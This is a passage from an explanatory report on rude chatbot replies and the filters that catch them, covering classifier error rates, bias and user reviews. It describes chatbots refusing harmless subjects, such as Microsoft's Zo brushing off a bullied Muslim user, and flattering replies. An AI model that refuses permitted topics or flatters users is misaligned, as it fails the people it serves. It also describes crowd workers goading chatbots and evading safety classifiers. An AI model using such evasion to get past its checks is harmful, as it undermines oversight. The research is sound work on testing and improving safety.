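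Jianghan's two insults probably had a common cause, or the first made the second more likely. Suppose that two hours of use produced 50 replies and that each had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of being an insult. Sessions with exactly one insult would then be about 400,000 times as common as sessions with two, yet no earlier case had reached the press.

The chance of an insult can also vary widely between contexts when the average is one in ten million. Suppose one reply in 100,000 comes in a context where the chance of an insult is 1%, and all other replies are safe. The average is still one in ten million, but a 50-reply session in the risky context has about a 40% chance of at least one insult. Nearly a quarter of the sessions with any insult would have two or more. So even if Tencent's "low-probability" is accurate for Yuanbao as a whole, it may be quite wrong for the conversation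 Jianghan was having.

For the same reason, developers can easily miss these insults in testing. If an insult appears once in ten million replies across randomly chosen conversations, a developer would have to generate about 30 million replies to have a 95% chance of seeing one. In the risky context, about 300 replies would be enough, but the developer would have to know which context to test.

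## How developers filter rude replies, and what the filters get wrong

Developers can't test every conversation that might lead to an insult, so they also use filters. They remove abusive text from the training data and automatically check messages and replies during chats. Filters stop many insults but miss others, and block harmless text too. The replacement for a blocked reply is often ill-suited and occasionally rude.

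### Removing text before training

Developers filter training data by running the collected text through a word list or a classifier and keeping whatever passes. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of doing this with Reddit conversations. One removed a reply if a classifier flagged either the reply or the conversation before it. The other removed all posts by any author who had more than 12% of their posts flagged.

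With no filtering, the classifier flagged 15.9% of the replies that a small model gave to Reddit threads. Removing individual replies from the training data cut this to 5.8%. Removing everything by certain authors cut it only to 11.1%, although this discarded 70% of the data instead of 30%. A lot of abuse apparently comes from people who are usually civil. After fine-tuning on polite conversations, the two filtered models were about equal, at 6.8% and 6.4%.

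A model trained only on clean text learns little about how to answer hostile messages. Chatbots at the time often copied the user's words, so Xu and colleagues warned that a model trained this way might repeat an insult.

Filters also remove harmless text about some groups more than others. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) tested four training-data filters on web sentences that mention people's gender or origin. Among sentences flagged by at least one of the filters, a list of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A toxicity classifier also flagged a harmless sentence about how to examine a wart.

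Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure is not the error rate for ordinary web text.

When users can teach a chatbot, a person can filter what they teach it. Pandorabots, a company that hosts chatbots, requires a human supervisor to approve anything a user teaches before other users can hear it. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, said in Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* that organised trolls had tried several times to corrupt the company's chatbot Mitsuku and failed. Human approval would have stopped most of the insults on SimSimi, but no team of supervisors could read its 141 million entries.

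### Word lists

A word list is the simplest filter to run during a conversation. The program searches a message or reply for listed strings and blocks the text if it finds one. Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018), in *Let's Talk About Race*, describe a public list called wordfilter that also matches parts of words. It blocks "Pakistan" and "homogenous" because both begin with a slur. The list's creator said he was "willing to lose a few words" so that fewer slurs got through. Schlesinger and colleagues object that a chatbot with this filter can't talk about an entire country. A list also can't distinguish a slur from the same word used with affection by members of the group it targets.

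Word lists miss a great deal too. Xu and colleagues blocked their chatbot from using any listed word in replies to Reddit threads. A classifier flagged 10.0% of its replies without a list, 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with another. The chatbot was still writing offensive replies with permitted words. A list is easy to run and predictable, so it suits the few words a service never wants to send, but it does little to stop contemptuous replies.

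### Classifiers trained by people who try to beat them

A service can run its safety classifier on the user's message, the chatbot's reply or both, sometimes with earlier messages as context. It blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Developers train the classifier on examples that people have labelled as offensive or safe.

Most labelled examples of offensive messages are easy to classify, so filters trained on them miss some harder ones. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to find messages that a filter would miss. The researchers began with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers wrote messages that they considered offensive but hoped the classifier would pass, with two tries to earn each of five points. The researchers then retrained the classifier on 1,000 of the messages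 that had got through and repeated the process.

Workers averaged 4.56 points out of five against the first version, 2.56 against the second and 1.6 against the third. They succeeded by avoiding obviously offensive words. Only 1.2 to 2.6% of their messages contained swearing, compared with 18.2% of messages from other workers who simply wrote something offensive. They also used "not" more often and used figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass".

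Dinan and colleagues scored the classifiers with a measure called F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged messages that really are offensive, with recall, the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the workers' trickiest messages, the final classifier scored 67.6, compared with 41.8 for one trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages. On the original Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. More than a quarter of the comments the final classifier flagged were harmless, up from about 15%.

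### Why a filter needs the conversation

A classifier that receives only a chatbot's reply has to score the same words the same way in every conversation. Dinan and colleagues give the example of "Yes, you should definitely do it!" as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?", but the same reply would be kind to someone thinking of taking up painting. The classifier will either block the encouragement or let the harmful answer through. It will also miss most replies that merely agree with an offensive comment, a behavior that *Just Say No* measured.

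In a fourth round, workers had to add an offensive reply to an existing conversation. Their average score rose to 2.89, although the classifier had learned from all three earlier rounds. Two replies show how workers could be offensive without using an offensive word. When a person said they cook sometimes but prefer to read, the worker answered "reading the menu doesnt count". When someone else mentioned working at a gas station, the reply was "i need to follow my dream to not work in a gas station".

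A classifier that received the conversation as well as the reply scored 66.4 on these messages, compared with 59.0 for one that received only the reply. Adding the conversation helped less, raising the score from 56.8 to 60.5, when the classifier had no information about where the reply began. A simpler program that averaged the words did worse with the conversation (23.6) than without it (37.1).

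A year later, Xu and colleagues had workers goad chatbots into offensive replies, because a chatbot's filter has to catch such replies. They collected 5,784 conversations. A classifier trained on these conversations scored 80.8 on new ones of the same kind, while the best of the other classifiers scored 61.5. A version that received only the latest message scored 78.3, so most of the gain came from training on this kind of conversation and only a little from including the earlier messages.

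OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards "can be less reliable in long interactions" (quoted in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, 2026).

### Guard models in 2026

Many developers now use guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to sort text into categories of harm. Llama Guard 3, for example, has 14 categories based on Meta's rules for using its models. When Stranisci and colleagues ran it on sentences that no training-data filter had flagged, more than two thirds of its warnings concerned intellectual property or privacy. A guard model can therefore sort text into its categories accurately and still pass a reply that calls a user's request stupid.

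Automatic moderators vary widely in how much harmful content they catch. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a comparison of such moderators, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, though both raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models did on average. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports that its model catches 93.2% of harmful replies when developers set it to flag at most 5% of safe ones, compared with 65.7% for the next best model. Users' requests were harder to judge, and the model caught 78.6% of the harmful ones.

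Guard models also disagree with each other. Among the models that Stranisci and colleagues tested, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had an agreement score of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement, but Llama Guard 3 scored only about 0.3 with either. The same sentence can pass in one app and be blocked in another, depending on which guard model the developer chose.

### Why most blocked replies can be harmless

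Suppose a service generates a million replies and 1,000 of them are rude. Its classifier catches 95% of the rude replies and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It blocks 950 rude replies and lets 50 through. It also blocks 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless replies, so fewer than 5% of the 20,930 blocked replies are rude.

If p is the share of replies that are rude, c the share of those that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless replies that it flags, then:

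share of blocked replies that were rude = c × p / (c × p + f × (1 − p))

The classifier seems much better in a test with more rude replies. When half the replies are rude, 98% of those it blocks are rude, but the figure falls to 84% when one in ten is rude, as in the tests by Dinan and colleagues. In ordinary chat, where rude replies are rare, even a small rate of false alarms means the classifier blocks far more acceptable replies than rude ones.

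Blocking 2% of harmless replies is a realistic error rate. *PGuard* (2026), which presents another guard model, reports that its versions blocked an average of 2.32 to 2.80% of harmless replies in real text conversations. They also blocked 3.69 to 5.05% of harmless user messages, which interrupts the conversation too. At 2% per reply, a user who receives 20 harmless replies has about a one in three chance of losing at least one, if the errors are independent. In practice the errors probably cluster, so a user who often mentions religion may lose several replies and another user none.

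Developers can change the threshold, but then they exchange one kind of error for another. In this invented example, the middle row is the classifier above:

| Setting | Rude replies stopped | Rude replies sent | Harmless replies blocked | Share of blocks that were rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 990 | 10 | 99,900 | 1% |
| Middle | 950 | 50 | 19,980 | 5% |
| Lenient | 700 | 300 | 999 | 41% |

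Some developers let their customers choose how a filter treats borderline text. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), the guard model Aegis-Guard comes in a "Defensive" version, which treats such text as unsafe, and a "Permissive" version, which treats it as safe.

### Dialect, quotation and jokes

Filters wrongly flag some groups of users more often than others. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Human labellers called fewer of these tweets offensive when told which dialect the writer was probably using. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which summarises this work, concludes that the labelling is part of the problem. If labellers mistake ordinary expressions in a dialect for abuse, the classifier learns to treat the dialect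 itself as a sign of abuse.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found the same bias in every one. A 2022 study by Sap's group found that labellers with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

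Five years after the first findings of bias, *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) still found it in most of the tools tested. The paper reports that Perspective, the scorer used in *RealToxicityPrompts*, scored a text ending "The police murder us" as more toxic than "African-Americans deserve to die respectfully."

Developers can reduce the error by training a classifier to detect abuse while relying less on signs of dialect. When Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) did this in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, false alarms for African American English fell substantially, and the classifier remained almost as good at finding hate speech. All these studies used social media posts or interviews, but a chatbot filter trained on similar labels would probably make similar mistakes about users' messages.

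Filters make the same mistake with identity words, because these words often appear in abusive examples. In the sample that Stranisci and colleagues used, Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The students would have kept a sentence that praised a story's lesbian character and its "African-American drag queen", but automatic systems flagged it.

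Quoted insults are harder to filter. "My boss called me a useless idiot. What should I say to him?" contains an insult, but the user is reporting it and asking for help. A filter that judges the words alone may block both the question and any answer that repeats the insult. Whether a joke is rude depends even more on who is speaking. A classifier can recognise "you muppet" as banter only if it receives enough of the earlier conversation.

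Ignoring words altogether would not fix these errors either. *Safety-Flag* gives the example of "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur and which one general-purpose model passed as safe. The right answer can also depend on the service's rules. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that some models wrongly blocked requests that only mentioned a harmful procedure, but acknowledges that many real services might want to block them.

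### Choosing among several drafts

A service can have its chatbot write several drafts and send one that passes its classifier, rather than discard the whole turn when the classifier flags a reply. Chai's app similarly chose among four drafts, but ranked them by how engaging they were likely to be.

Generating several drafts and sending the first one that passes is good at avoiding unnecessary blocks, but it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. Suppose a hostile conversation gives each draft a 50% chance of being rude, and the classifier has the same error rates as before. With one draft, the user gets a harmless reply 49% of the time, a rude one 2.5% of the time and a canned one otherwise. With up to four drafts, the user gets a harmless reply about 90% of the time and a canned one only 5.5% of the time. But the rate of rude replies rises to 4.6%, because each new draft is another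 chance for a rude one to get past the classifier.

Sending the draft with the lowest score, instead of the first to pass, might reduce these misses. It would not help with a type of insult that the classifier consistently scores as safe. If the classifier scores each draft without the preceding conversation, a draft that politely agrees with a slur may well get the lowest score of the four. Writing four drafts also takes more computation than writing one, and the service can't show the reply word by word as it is written, because it must first choose a draft.

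### Canned replies and changes of subject

When a filter blocks a reply and there is no other draft, the service has to send something else. Xu and colleagues tried two substitutes. One was a fixed apology that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say." The other was an offer to change the subject to one that the program picked at random from 1,087 safe topics.

Changing the subject could work well. When a user said that old people were gross, the unfiltered chatbot agreed, while the filtered one suggested talking about the musician Gary Numan. But the program chose the topic regardless of what the user had said. In one training example, a person writes "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and the replacement reply suggests talking about Party City, a chain of party shops. That is safer than the original reply, "I accept that I hate you too", but it would be ill-suited if the person was unhappy.

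The researchers tested safety with 180 conversations in which people had goaded a chatbot. Each version of their chatbot, BlenderBot, wrote the next reply, and three people judged whether it was acceptable. To test how engaging the versions were, the researchers had other people compare ordinary conversations held with the filtered and unfiltered chatbots and choose which chatbot they would rather talk to at length. In the third column below, 50% means a tie.

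| Version | Acceptable replies when goaded | Preferred to the unfiltered chatbot | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55.0% | – | – |
| Classifier from Dinan and colleagues | 78.2% | 55% | 4.9% |
| Newer classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Classifier trained on goading | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Topic filter | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| Newer classifier and topic filter | 92.2% | 50% | 8.0% |
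| Classifier trained on goading and topic filter | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |

The topic filter blocked politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, sex and dating. Used alone, it was the only filter in the table that made the chatbot significantly less engaging. Xu and colleagues suggest that it changed the subject too often. That can't be the whole explanation, because with the newer classifier added, the chatbot was no longer significantly less engaging, even though the rate of subject changes stayed at 8.0%. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, and some of it may be chance.

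In 2020, the best classifier raised the share of acceptable replies from 55.0% to 94.4% with no significant loss of engagingness, but the two results come from different kinds of conversation. People judged engagingness in ordinary chat, where the filter changed the subject in only 0.3% of replies, so most of them never saw it work. In the conversations where the filter did step in, people judged only whether the replies were acceptable, so a chatbot that changed the subject after every message would also have done very well.

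Xu and colleagues also trained the chatbot itself to give the substitute replies, by replacing offensive exchanges in its training data. Trained behavior is harder to remove than a separate filter, which anyone who downloads an open model can take out. The version trained to change the subject gave acceptable replies 75.6% of the time and was about as engaging as the original. The version trained to apologize was less engaging, losing to the original 40% to 60%, a significant difference.

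Training a chatbot to give a canned reply also makes it hard to control how often it uses that reply. When the researchers increased the weight of the apology examples tenfold, flagged replies to Reddit threads fell from 4.5% to 0.4%, but the share of replies to those threads that contained an apology rose from 17.1% to 83.4%.

A canned reply can still be the best answer to real abuse. Xu and colleagues cite a comparison in which deflecting an offensive remark and using the user's name was better at preventing further offensive remarks than confronting the user or asking why they had said it. The chatbot company Automat answered gratuitous swearing with a straight-faced emoji, and its co-founder told Quartz that this worked really well.

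### Zo

A chatbot that avoids whole subjects can rebuff users who mention them, as Microsoft's Zo did. Microsoft released Zo months after Tay's failure, gave it the manner of a teenage girl, and blocked it from discussing politics and religion. A Quartz journalist tested it periodically for more than a year. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied with sympathy and asked what had happened, but when she wrote that she was bullied for being Muslim, it answered "so i really have no interest in chatting about religion".

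The filter was also inconsistent. Zo dismissed the journalist's remark that a song had played at her bar mitzvah, but replied cheerfully about going to church on Sunday. If she kept returning to a blocked subject, Zo eventually ended the conversation with "like im better than u bye".

Zo's brush-offs, which Microsoft had written or approved in advance, were rude as well as ill-suited. When a user confided in Zo, it called her problem boring. The filter had replaced what might have been a kind reply with a contemptuous one. Its designers presumably had trolls in mind, but many of Zo's intended users were teenagers, for whom a bar mitzvah is a normal thing to mention.

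Despite the block, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent" and commented on the capture of Osama bin Laden. A filter that looks for particular words in the user's message can't stop the chatbot from raising a forbidden subject itself.

Microsoft told Quartz that it used "checks and balances to protect [Zo] from exploitation". Soon after the journalist asked for comment, Zo became less abrupt about some terms. When the journalist mentioned Jews or Arabs, Zo now tried to change the subject, but still eventually left the conversation. Her article describes one person's experience of one chatbot, but sending the same message with and without the word "Muslim" gave a clear comparison. Microsoft shut Zo down in 2019.

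### How users react to refusals

Today's assistants rarely end a conversation rudely, but they do refuse requests, and the wording of a refusal affects how users judge it. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared several styles of refusal. People found brief refusals that gave no reason the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked refusals that diverted them to something else.

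Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate eight replies each. Every participant received a request to imagine making, along with an innocent or harmful motive. For example, they might be asking for classic jokes to put in a coffee-table book, or to turn against a group of people. They then read a prepared reply in one of five styles:

| Style | What the reply does | How people rated it |
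|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Gives everything the user asked for | Best |
| Partial answer | Gives general information and leaves out usable detail | Best of the refusals |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | In between |
| Redirection | Declines and offers something related | In between, slightly below an explanation |
| Flat refusal | Declines and says no more | Worst |

Zheng and colleagues found that a partial answer lowered people's ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal. The style of the reply affected ratings far more than the user's motive did. They conclude that developers should focus on wording refusals thoughtfully rather than on detecting bad intentions. The nine language models they tested seldom gave partial answers, and the reward models they tested often ranked such answers last.

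These ratings are a poor guide to where the limits should be, since people preferred a full answer even when they were pretending to have a harmful motive. Satisfaction scores also miss a drawback of partial answers, which the study defines as appearing cooperative but being deliberately vague, without stating that the chatbot is refusing. A user may think that the chatbot has told them all it can. An explained refusal is more honest, though it annoys people slightly more.

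A chatbot's explanation for refusing a request can also come across as rude. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language of refusals and found that they tend to open with an apology and then raise the moral stakes. A user who has asked an innocent question may reasonably hear an accusation, even though the refusal was meant to prevent offence. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) also cites research on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help someone get round a rule even when the rule is unjust or absurd.

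### The case for strict filters

Most complaints about filters come from people whose harmless messages were blocked. Users don't know when a filter has spared them an insult, so they have no reason to praise the filter. Judging filters by complaints therefore makes strict ones look worse than they are.

The harm done by each kind of error matters more. In the example of a million replies, the classifier blocks 19,980 harmless replies to stop 950 rude ones, or about 21 for each. The classifier is worth using if a rude reply does more than 21 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one. A mild joke sent to an adult who enjoys cheek probably doesn't do that much harm, but a death threat sent to a ten-year-old almost certainly does. Stopping such a threat might even justify the strict setting, which blocks about 100 harmless replies for each rude one.

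Children also have fewer ways to protect themselves. A child may believe a chatbot's threat or be deeply hurt by its contempt. Parents of teenagers who died by suicide have sued Character Technologies and OpenAI, and *Is Length Really A Liability?* cites these cases as evidence of harm from long conversations. The cases concern dangerous replies rather than insults, but they give companies a strong reason to prefer too much filtering to too little. Zheng and colleagues studied only adults, so their participants' dislike of refusals is weak evidence of what is best for a child.

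But strict limits on subjects can hurt the children they should protect, as a bullied Muslim girl would have found with Zo. A service for children can set a low threshold for blocking contempt, threats and sexual language in the chatbot's replies and still let users bring up religion, race or bullying. Its canned replies also need to suit a child who has said something painful, because a filter this strict will send them to many children who have done nothing wrong.

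## What users enjoy and what they object to in reviews and surveys

How strict a filter should be depends partly on how much users mind rudeness compared with dullness. App reviews give some idea of this because users choose what to praise and complain about. Survey answers are easier to compare because everyone gets the same questions, but they miss anything the researchers didn't think to ask about.

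### Reviews of open-domain chatbots

Svikhnushina, Placinta and Pu (2021), at the Swiss university EPFL, studied chatbot reviews on Google Play and concluded that users mostly valued being entertained. Their paper, *User Expectations of Conversational Chatbots Based on Online Reviews*, is the most detailed study of user reviews. Placinta describes the method and counts more fully in *Discovering User Motivations and Experience of Open-Domain Chatbots Through App Reviews*.

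Placinta chose 17 of 41 chatbots, although the report lists only 16. They fell into four bands by average rating, from ChattyBot at 2.1 stars to the mental-health chatbot Wysa at 4.8. Together they had 275,954 reviews. Placinta removed reviews with fewer than 50 characters or ten words, and those that an automatic tool scored as completely neutral. This left 75,790 reviews, or 27%.

The minimum length may have made fun look less common than it was. It excluded comments as short as "so funny lol", and users with a grievance are more likely to write at length than users who are delighted.

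Two people then read the same 480 reviews, 120 from each band, and separately marked what each reviewer praised or complained about. Their agreement was 0.65 for complaints and 0.61 for praise, where 1 is perfect. These are some of the things they found:

| What the reviewer mentioned | Reviews | Share of the 480 |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is good company | 103 | 21.5% |
| It repeats itself | 64 | 13.3% |
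| It is fun | 63 | 13.1% |
| It goes off topic | 56 | 11.7% |
| It asks for personal information or claims to watch the user | 49 | 10.2% |
| It seems to care | 48 | 10.0% |
| It insults the user | 32 | 6.7% |
| It asks intimate questions | 29 | 6.0% |
| It makes threats | 14 | 2.9% |
| It is polite | 5 | 1.0% |

Reviewers complained 120 times about repetition and changes of topic, and 46 times about insults and threats. Most of the replies they complained about were therefore ill-suited rather than rude. The percentages don't describe chatbot users in general, because Placinta took as many reviews from the worst-rated apps as from the best-rated.

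Only five reviewers praised a chatbot for being polite. Placinta's politeness group also includes praise for chatbots that let users vent, but 128 of its 157 mentions are complaints. People seem to notice courtesy mainly when it is missing.

### What went with high and low ratings

Placinta used regression to estimate how much each kind of praise or complaint added to a review's star rating or took away from it. In simplified form, the calculation is:

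predicted rating = b₀ + b₁ × fun + b₂ × rude + …

Here "fun" is 1 if the reviewer called the chatbot fun and 0 otherwise, and "rude" works the same way. The program chooses the values of b that bring the predictions closest to the real ratings. Placinta then dropped the weakest factors one by one until every remaining factor had a p-value of at most 0.15. This is looser than the usual limit of 0.05, so a few of the remaining factors may be there by chance.

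Star ratings tended to be higher with fun and politeness, and lower with rudeness, threats, prying, intimate questions and repetition. Together, these factors accounted for 63% of the variation.

A second regression predicted the reviewer's feeling, on a scale from −2 for angry or frightened to 2 for thankful, and accounted for 64% of the variation. This result is weaker than it looks because the same two people judged both the feelings and the complaints, and someone who has just marked a review as "rude" is likely to mark its author as angry too. The star ratings avoid this problem because they came from the users themselves.

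Placinta shows the individual effects in charts and gives only their rough order in the text. Company, caring and fun improved users' feelings most. Prying did the most damage, especially when a chatbot said it could see the user through the camera. Intimate questions and repetition came next.

This order partly reflects how often reviewers mentioned each complaint, so it doesn't show that users mind an insult less than a personal question. Placinta put all the factors on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation, which is smaller for rarer complaints. If prying, insults and threats each lowered a chatbot's rating by exactly one star, their effects on this scale would be 0.30, 0.25 and 0.17, because fewer reviewers mentioned insults than prying, and fewest mentioned threats. A threat could therefore lower a rating more than prying does and still rank below it.

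A third regression predicted whether reviewers recommended the app. Rudeness and threats counted against a recommendation. Company, caring and showing emotion helped, but fun no longer did. A user may enjoy silly answers without wanting to recommend the app to a friend. But this regression explained only 17% of the variation, so it is weak evidence that fun doesn't matter.

### Whether fun makes up for rudeness

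Placinta's regressions can't show whether users mind a chatbot's rudeness less when they're having fun. They include separate terms for fun and rudeness but no interaction between the two, so the predicted penalty for rudeness is the same whether or not the user had fun.

Suppose an ordinary review gets three stars, fun adds one and rudeness takes away 1.5. The formula gives a chatbot that is both fun and rude 2.5 stars. But perhaps only bored users mind the insults, and those who are having fun would give it four. To detect this, the formula needs another term:

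predicted rating = b₀ + b₁ × fun + b₂ × rude + b₃ × fun × rude + …

The new term counts only when a review mentions both. In the example, b₃ would be 1.5, which cancels the penalty for rudeness.

Adding the term would not have helped much with only 480 reviews. Fun appears in 63 and rudeness in 32, so if the two were unrelated, about four reviews would mention both. A researcher would need to code thousands of reviews or search specifically for funny, rude chatbots.

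The coding may also have hidden some of the users who enjoyed being insulted. Placinta's list of codes puts "rude" among the problems and "sense of humor" among the strengths, so a review that called the chatbot's cheek hilarious might count only under the strengths. The reviews marked "rude" would then come mostly from people who disliked the rudeness.

### SimSimi's 4.3 stars

SimSimi, whose users write its replies, averaged 4.3 stars in Placinta's data. That was the highest rating of the eight apps listed under entertainment, although SimSimi had already gone offline in Ireland and Brazil over abusive messages.

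Many users can be unhappy even when the average rating is 4.3 stars. If everyone had given either one star or five, 17.5% would have given one. Ratings this divided are quite realistic. Reviewers who called their chatbot "it" gave an average of 3.05 stars, with a standard deviation of 1.78. With an average near three, the standard deviation reaches its maximum of about 2 only if everyone gives one star or five, so a value of 1.78 means that at least seven in ten of these reviewers did.

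People with mild opinions are less likely to write a review, so reviewers are not typical users. Some of the people hurt by SimSimi's replies may not have used the app. A pupil in Dublin could be the target of insults stored under her name without installing it, and her classmates might give the app five stars for those insults.

We also can't tell from the rating whether rudeness made SimSimi popular, because nobody has compared it with an otherwise identical version that never insults anyone. Users may have liked its unpredictability or the chance to teach it, and put up with the abuse. The apps in the top band, rated 4.6 to 4.8, were the companion Replika, two mental-health chatbots and one for practising English, none of them purely for entertainment.

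### What reviewers wanted next

Placinta also searched the 75,790 reviews for wishes about future chatbots, using phrases such as "I wish" and "please fix". After filtering the results by topic and reading what was left, Placinta found 169 reviews with specific requests. The most common request, with 49 mentions, was for the chatbot to remember earlier conversations. Wanting the chatbot to show more emotion had 22 mentions.

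These numbers are a poor measure of how many users wanted better manners, because Placinta kept only the reviews that seemed to concern attentiveness or empathy. Several reviewers did describe ill-suited replies. One told a chatbot that it was so sweet it was giving them diabetes, and the chatbot took the remark literally. Another complained that Replika talked like a self-help book and that its constant praise sounded "empty". A third said it always agreed and wanted it to offer a different perspective. Users were making these complaints about flattery years before OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update.

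Users may tolerate more cheek as they get to know a chatbot. *From Paper to Card* (2024), a study of how to present research to designers, reproduces passages on this from the published review study. Svikhnushina and colleagues wrote that rude, threatening or prying chatbots made people apprehensive or angry, and that these people soon stopped using the chatbots. They thought that early rudeness would probably hurt satisfaction, but that some users might want a cheekier chatbot once they had bonded with it. One reviewer complained that a chatbot still felt "a little bit canned" after months of learning.

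The two observations are compatible, but the second concerns only some users, and the researchers did not track whether anyone's taste changed over time. People who hated the early rudeness would have left before they could come to like it.

Users have continued to complain about unwanted intimacy from newer companion apps. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), the study of companion-chatbot reviews discussed earlier, is entirely about this problem.

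### The PEACE model

Placinta sorted the praise and complaints using PEACE, a model that Ekaterina Svikhnushina and Pearl Pu developed from interviews and a large survey. The name stands for politeness, entertainment, attentive curiosity and empathy. Attentive curiosity means taking an interest in the user, for example by asking questions and remembering the answers.

For *Social and Emotional Etiquette of Chatbots*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2020) interviewed 18 people in October 2019, for about 40 minutes each. They chose people with little experience of chatbots so that the faults of existing ones would not limit what participants imagined. None had used a dedicated open-domain chatbot.

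Sixteen of the 18 participants were interested in chatbots with better emotional skills. They wanted a chatbot to share their happiness but not mirror their anger. One suggested that the chatbot tell an angry user it could not talk to them like that and would turn itself off if they didn't calm down. Microsoft's Zo also ended conversations, but much less politely.

The interviewees disagreed about how friendly a chatbot should be. One wanted an online friend who could be both a diary and a psychologist. Another found the warmth of service in the United States intrusive and preferred polite, more formal service. Several said very positive replies from someone they barely knew would seem odd, and they expected a chatbot to become familiar gradually. The men tended to talk more about playfulness and the women more about support, but 18 people are too few to establish a difference between the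 sexes.

For *Key Qualities of Conversational Chatbots*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2021) surveyed a much larger group about their preferences, expectations and concerns. They analysed the answers with structural equation modelling, which estimates how qualities that cannot be measured directly relate to one another.

The method has two parts. The first links the questions to the qualities. Nobody can measure politeness with a ruler, so researchers ask several questions about it and treat the answers as imperfect signs of one underlying quality:

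answer = loading × quality + error

A question with a high loading is a good indicator of the quality being measured. If people's answers to the "politeness" questions are only weakly correlated, the questions probably don't all measure the same quality.

The second part draws arrows, called paths, between the qualities and gives each one a number. The program chooses all the loadings and paths so that the correlations the model predicts match those in the real answers as closely as possible. Suppose the path from politeness to entertainment is 0.5, the path from entertainment to acceptance is 0.4, and a direct path from politeness to acceptance is 0.1. The total effect of politeness on acceptance is then:

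0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3

In this invented example, two thirds of the effect of politeness comes through entertainment, so researchers who looked only at the direct effect might wrongly conclude that politeness hardly matters. An experiment in *Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) may show a similar pattern. Politeness increased enjoyment but had no significant direct effect on satisfaction. One explanation the paper offers is that politeness affects satisfaction through enjoyment.

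Svikhnushina and Pu found that the four PEACE qualities best predicted whether people would accept a chatbot. In a longer paper, *PEACE* (2022), they analysed how the qualities depend on one another and how people's attitudes and concerns affect what they expect. According to *From Paper to Card*, Svikhnushina and Pu regarded politeness as the deciding factor for adoption.

Only five people in 480 praised politeness in the reviews, but this need not conflict with the survey. The survey asked people what they wanted from a chatbot, while the reviewers described what had struck them about a real one, so nearly everyone may require politeness even though hardly anyone praises it. Svikhnushina's 2023 thesis, *Towards Novel Evaluation Methods for Social Dialog Systems*, describes a wider gap between what people expect of chatbots and what they experience. What people say they would accept is also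 a poor guide to what they will use, and someone who asks for a courteous chatbot may still enjoy using a rude one.

### Five replies at once

A chatbot can annoy people less by giving them several replies to choose from, even if the replies themselves are no better. *The Effect of Multiple Replies for Natural Language Generation Chatbots* (Chen, 2022) tested this with a chatbot that answered each message with either one reply or five. The five replies appeared together, as in a group chat, so users could choose among them instead of seeing only the one draft a filter had picked.

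Chen's reasoning starts from a simple calculation. If each reply has a 40% chance of being suitable, and the replies are independent, the chance that at least one of five is suitable is:

1 − (1 − 0.4)⁵ = 92%

The real gain would be smaller, because a model that misunderstands a message is likely to misunderstand it in all five replies.

Chen recruited 102 people in Taiwan, with an average age of 22, and the statistical tests imply that the analysis included 98. Everyone tried four versions of the chatbot in random order, sending ten messages to each. The versions showed either one reply or five, with either anonymous pictures or characters from the anime series *Attack on Titan*. GPT-2 wrote many candidate replies, and a second model ranked them by how well they fitted the conversation. The single-reply versions showed only the top-ranked reply, so the four extra replies in the other versions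 had ranked lower.

After each version, participants filled in a questionnaire about the chatbot's usability, which is normally scored out of 100:

| Pictures | One reply | Five replies |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 29.0 | 30.9 |
| Anime characters | 30.5 | 37.5 |

On average, five replies scored about 4.5 points higher than one, a statistically significant difference. Most of the gain came with the anime characters, perhaps because they made the replies look like remarks from different people. That pattern could be chance, since the combined effect of replies and pictures was not significant. All four scores were low, so the chatbot was still poor with five replies.

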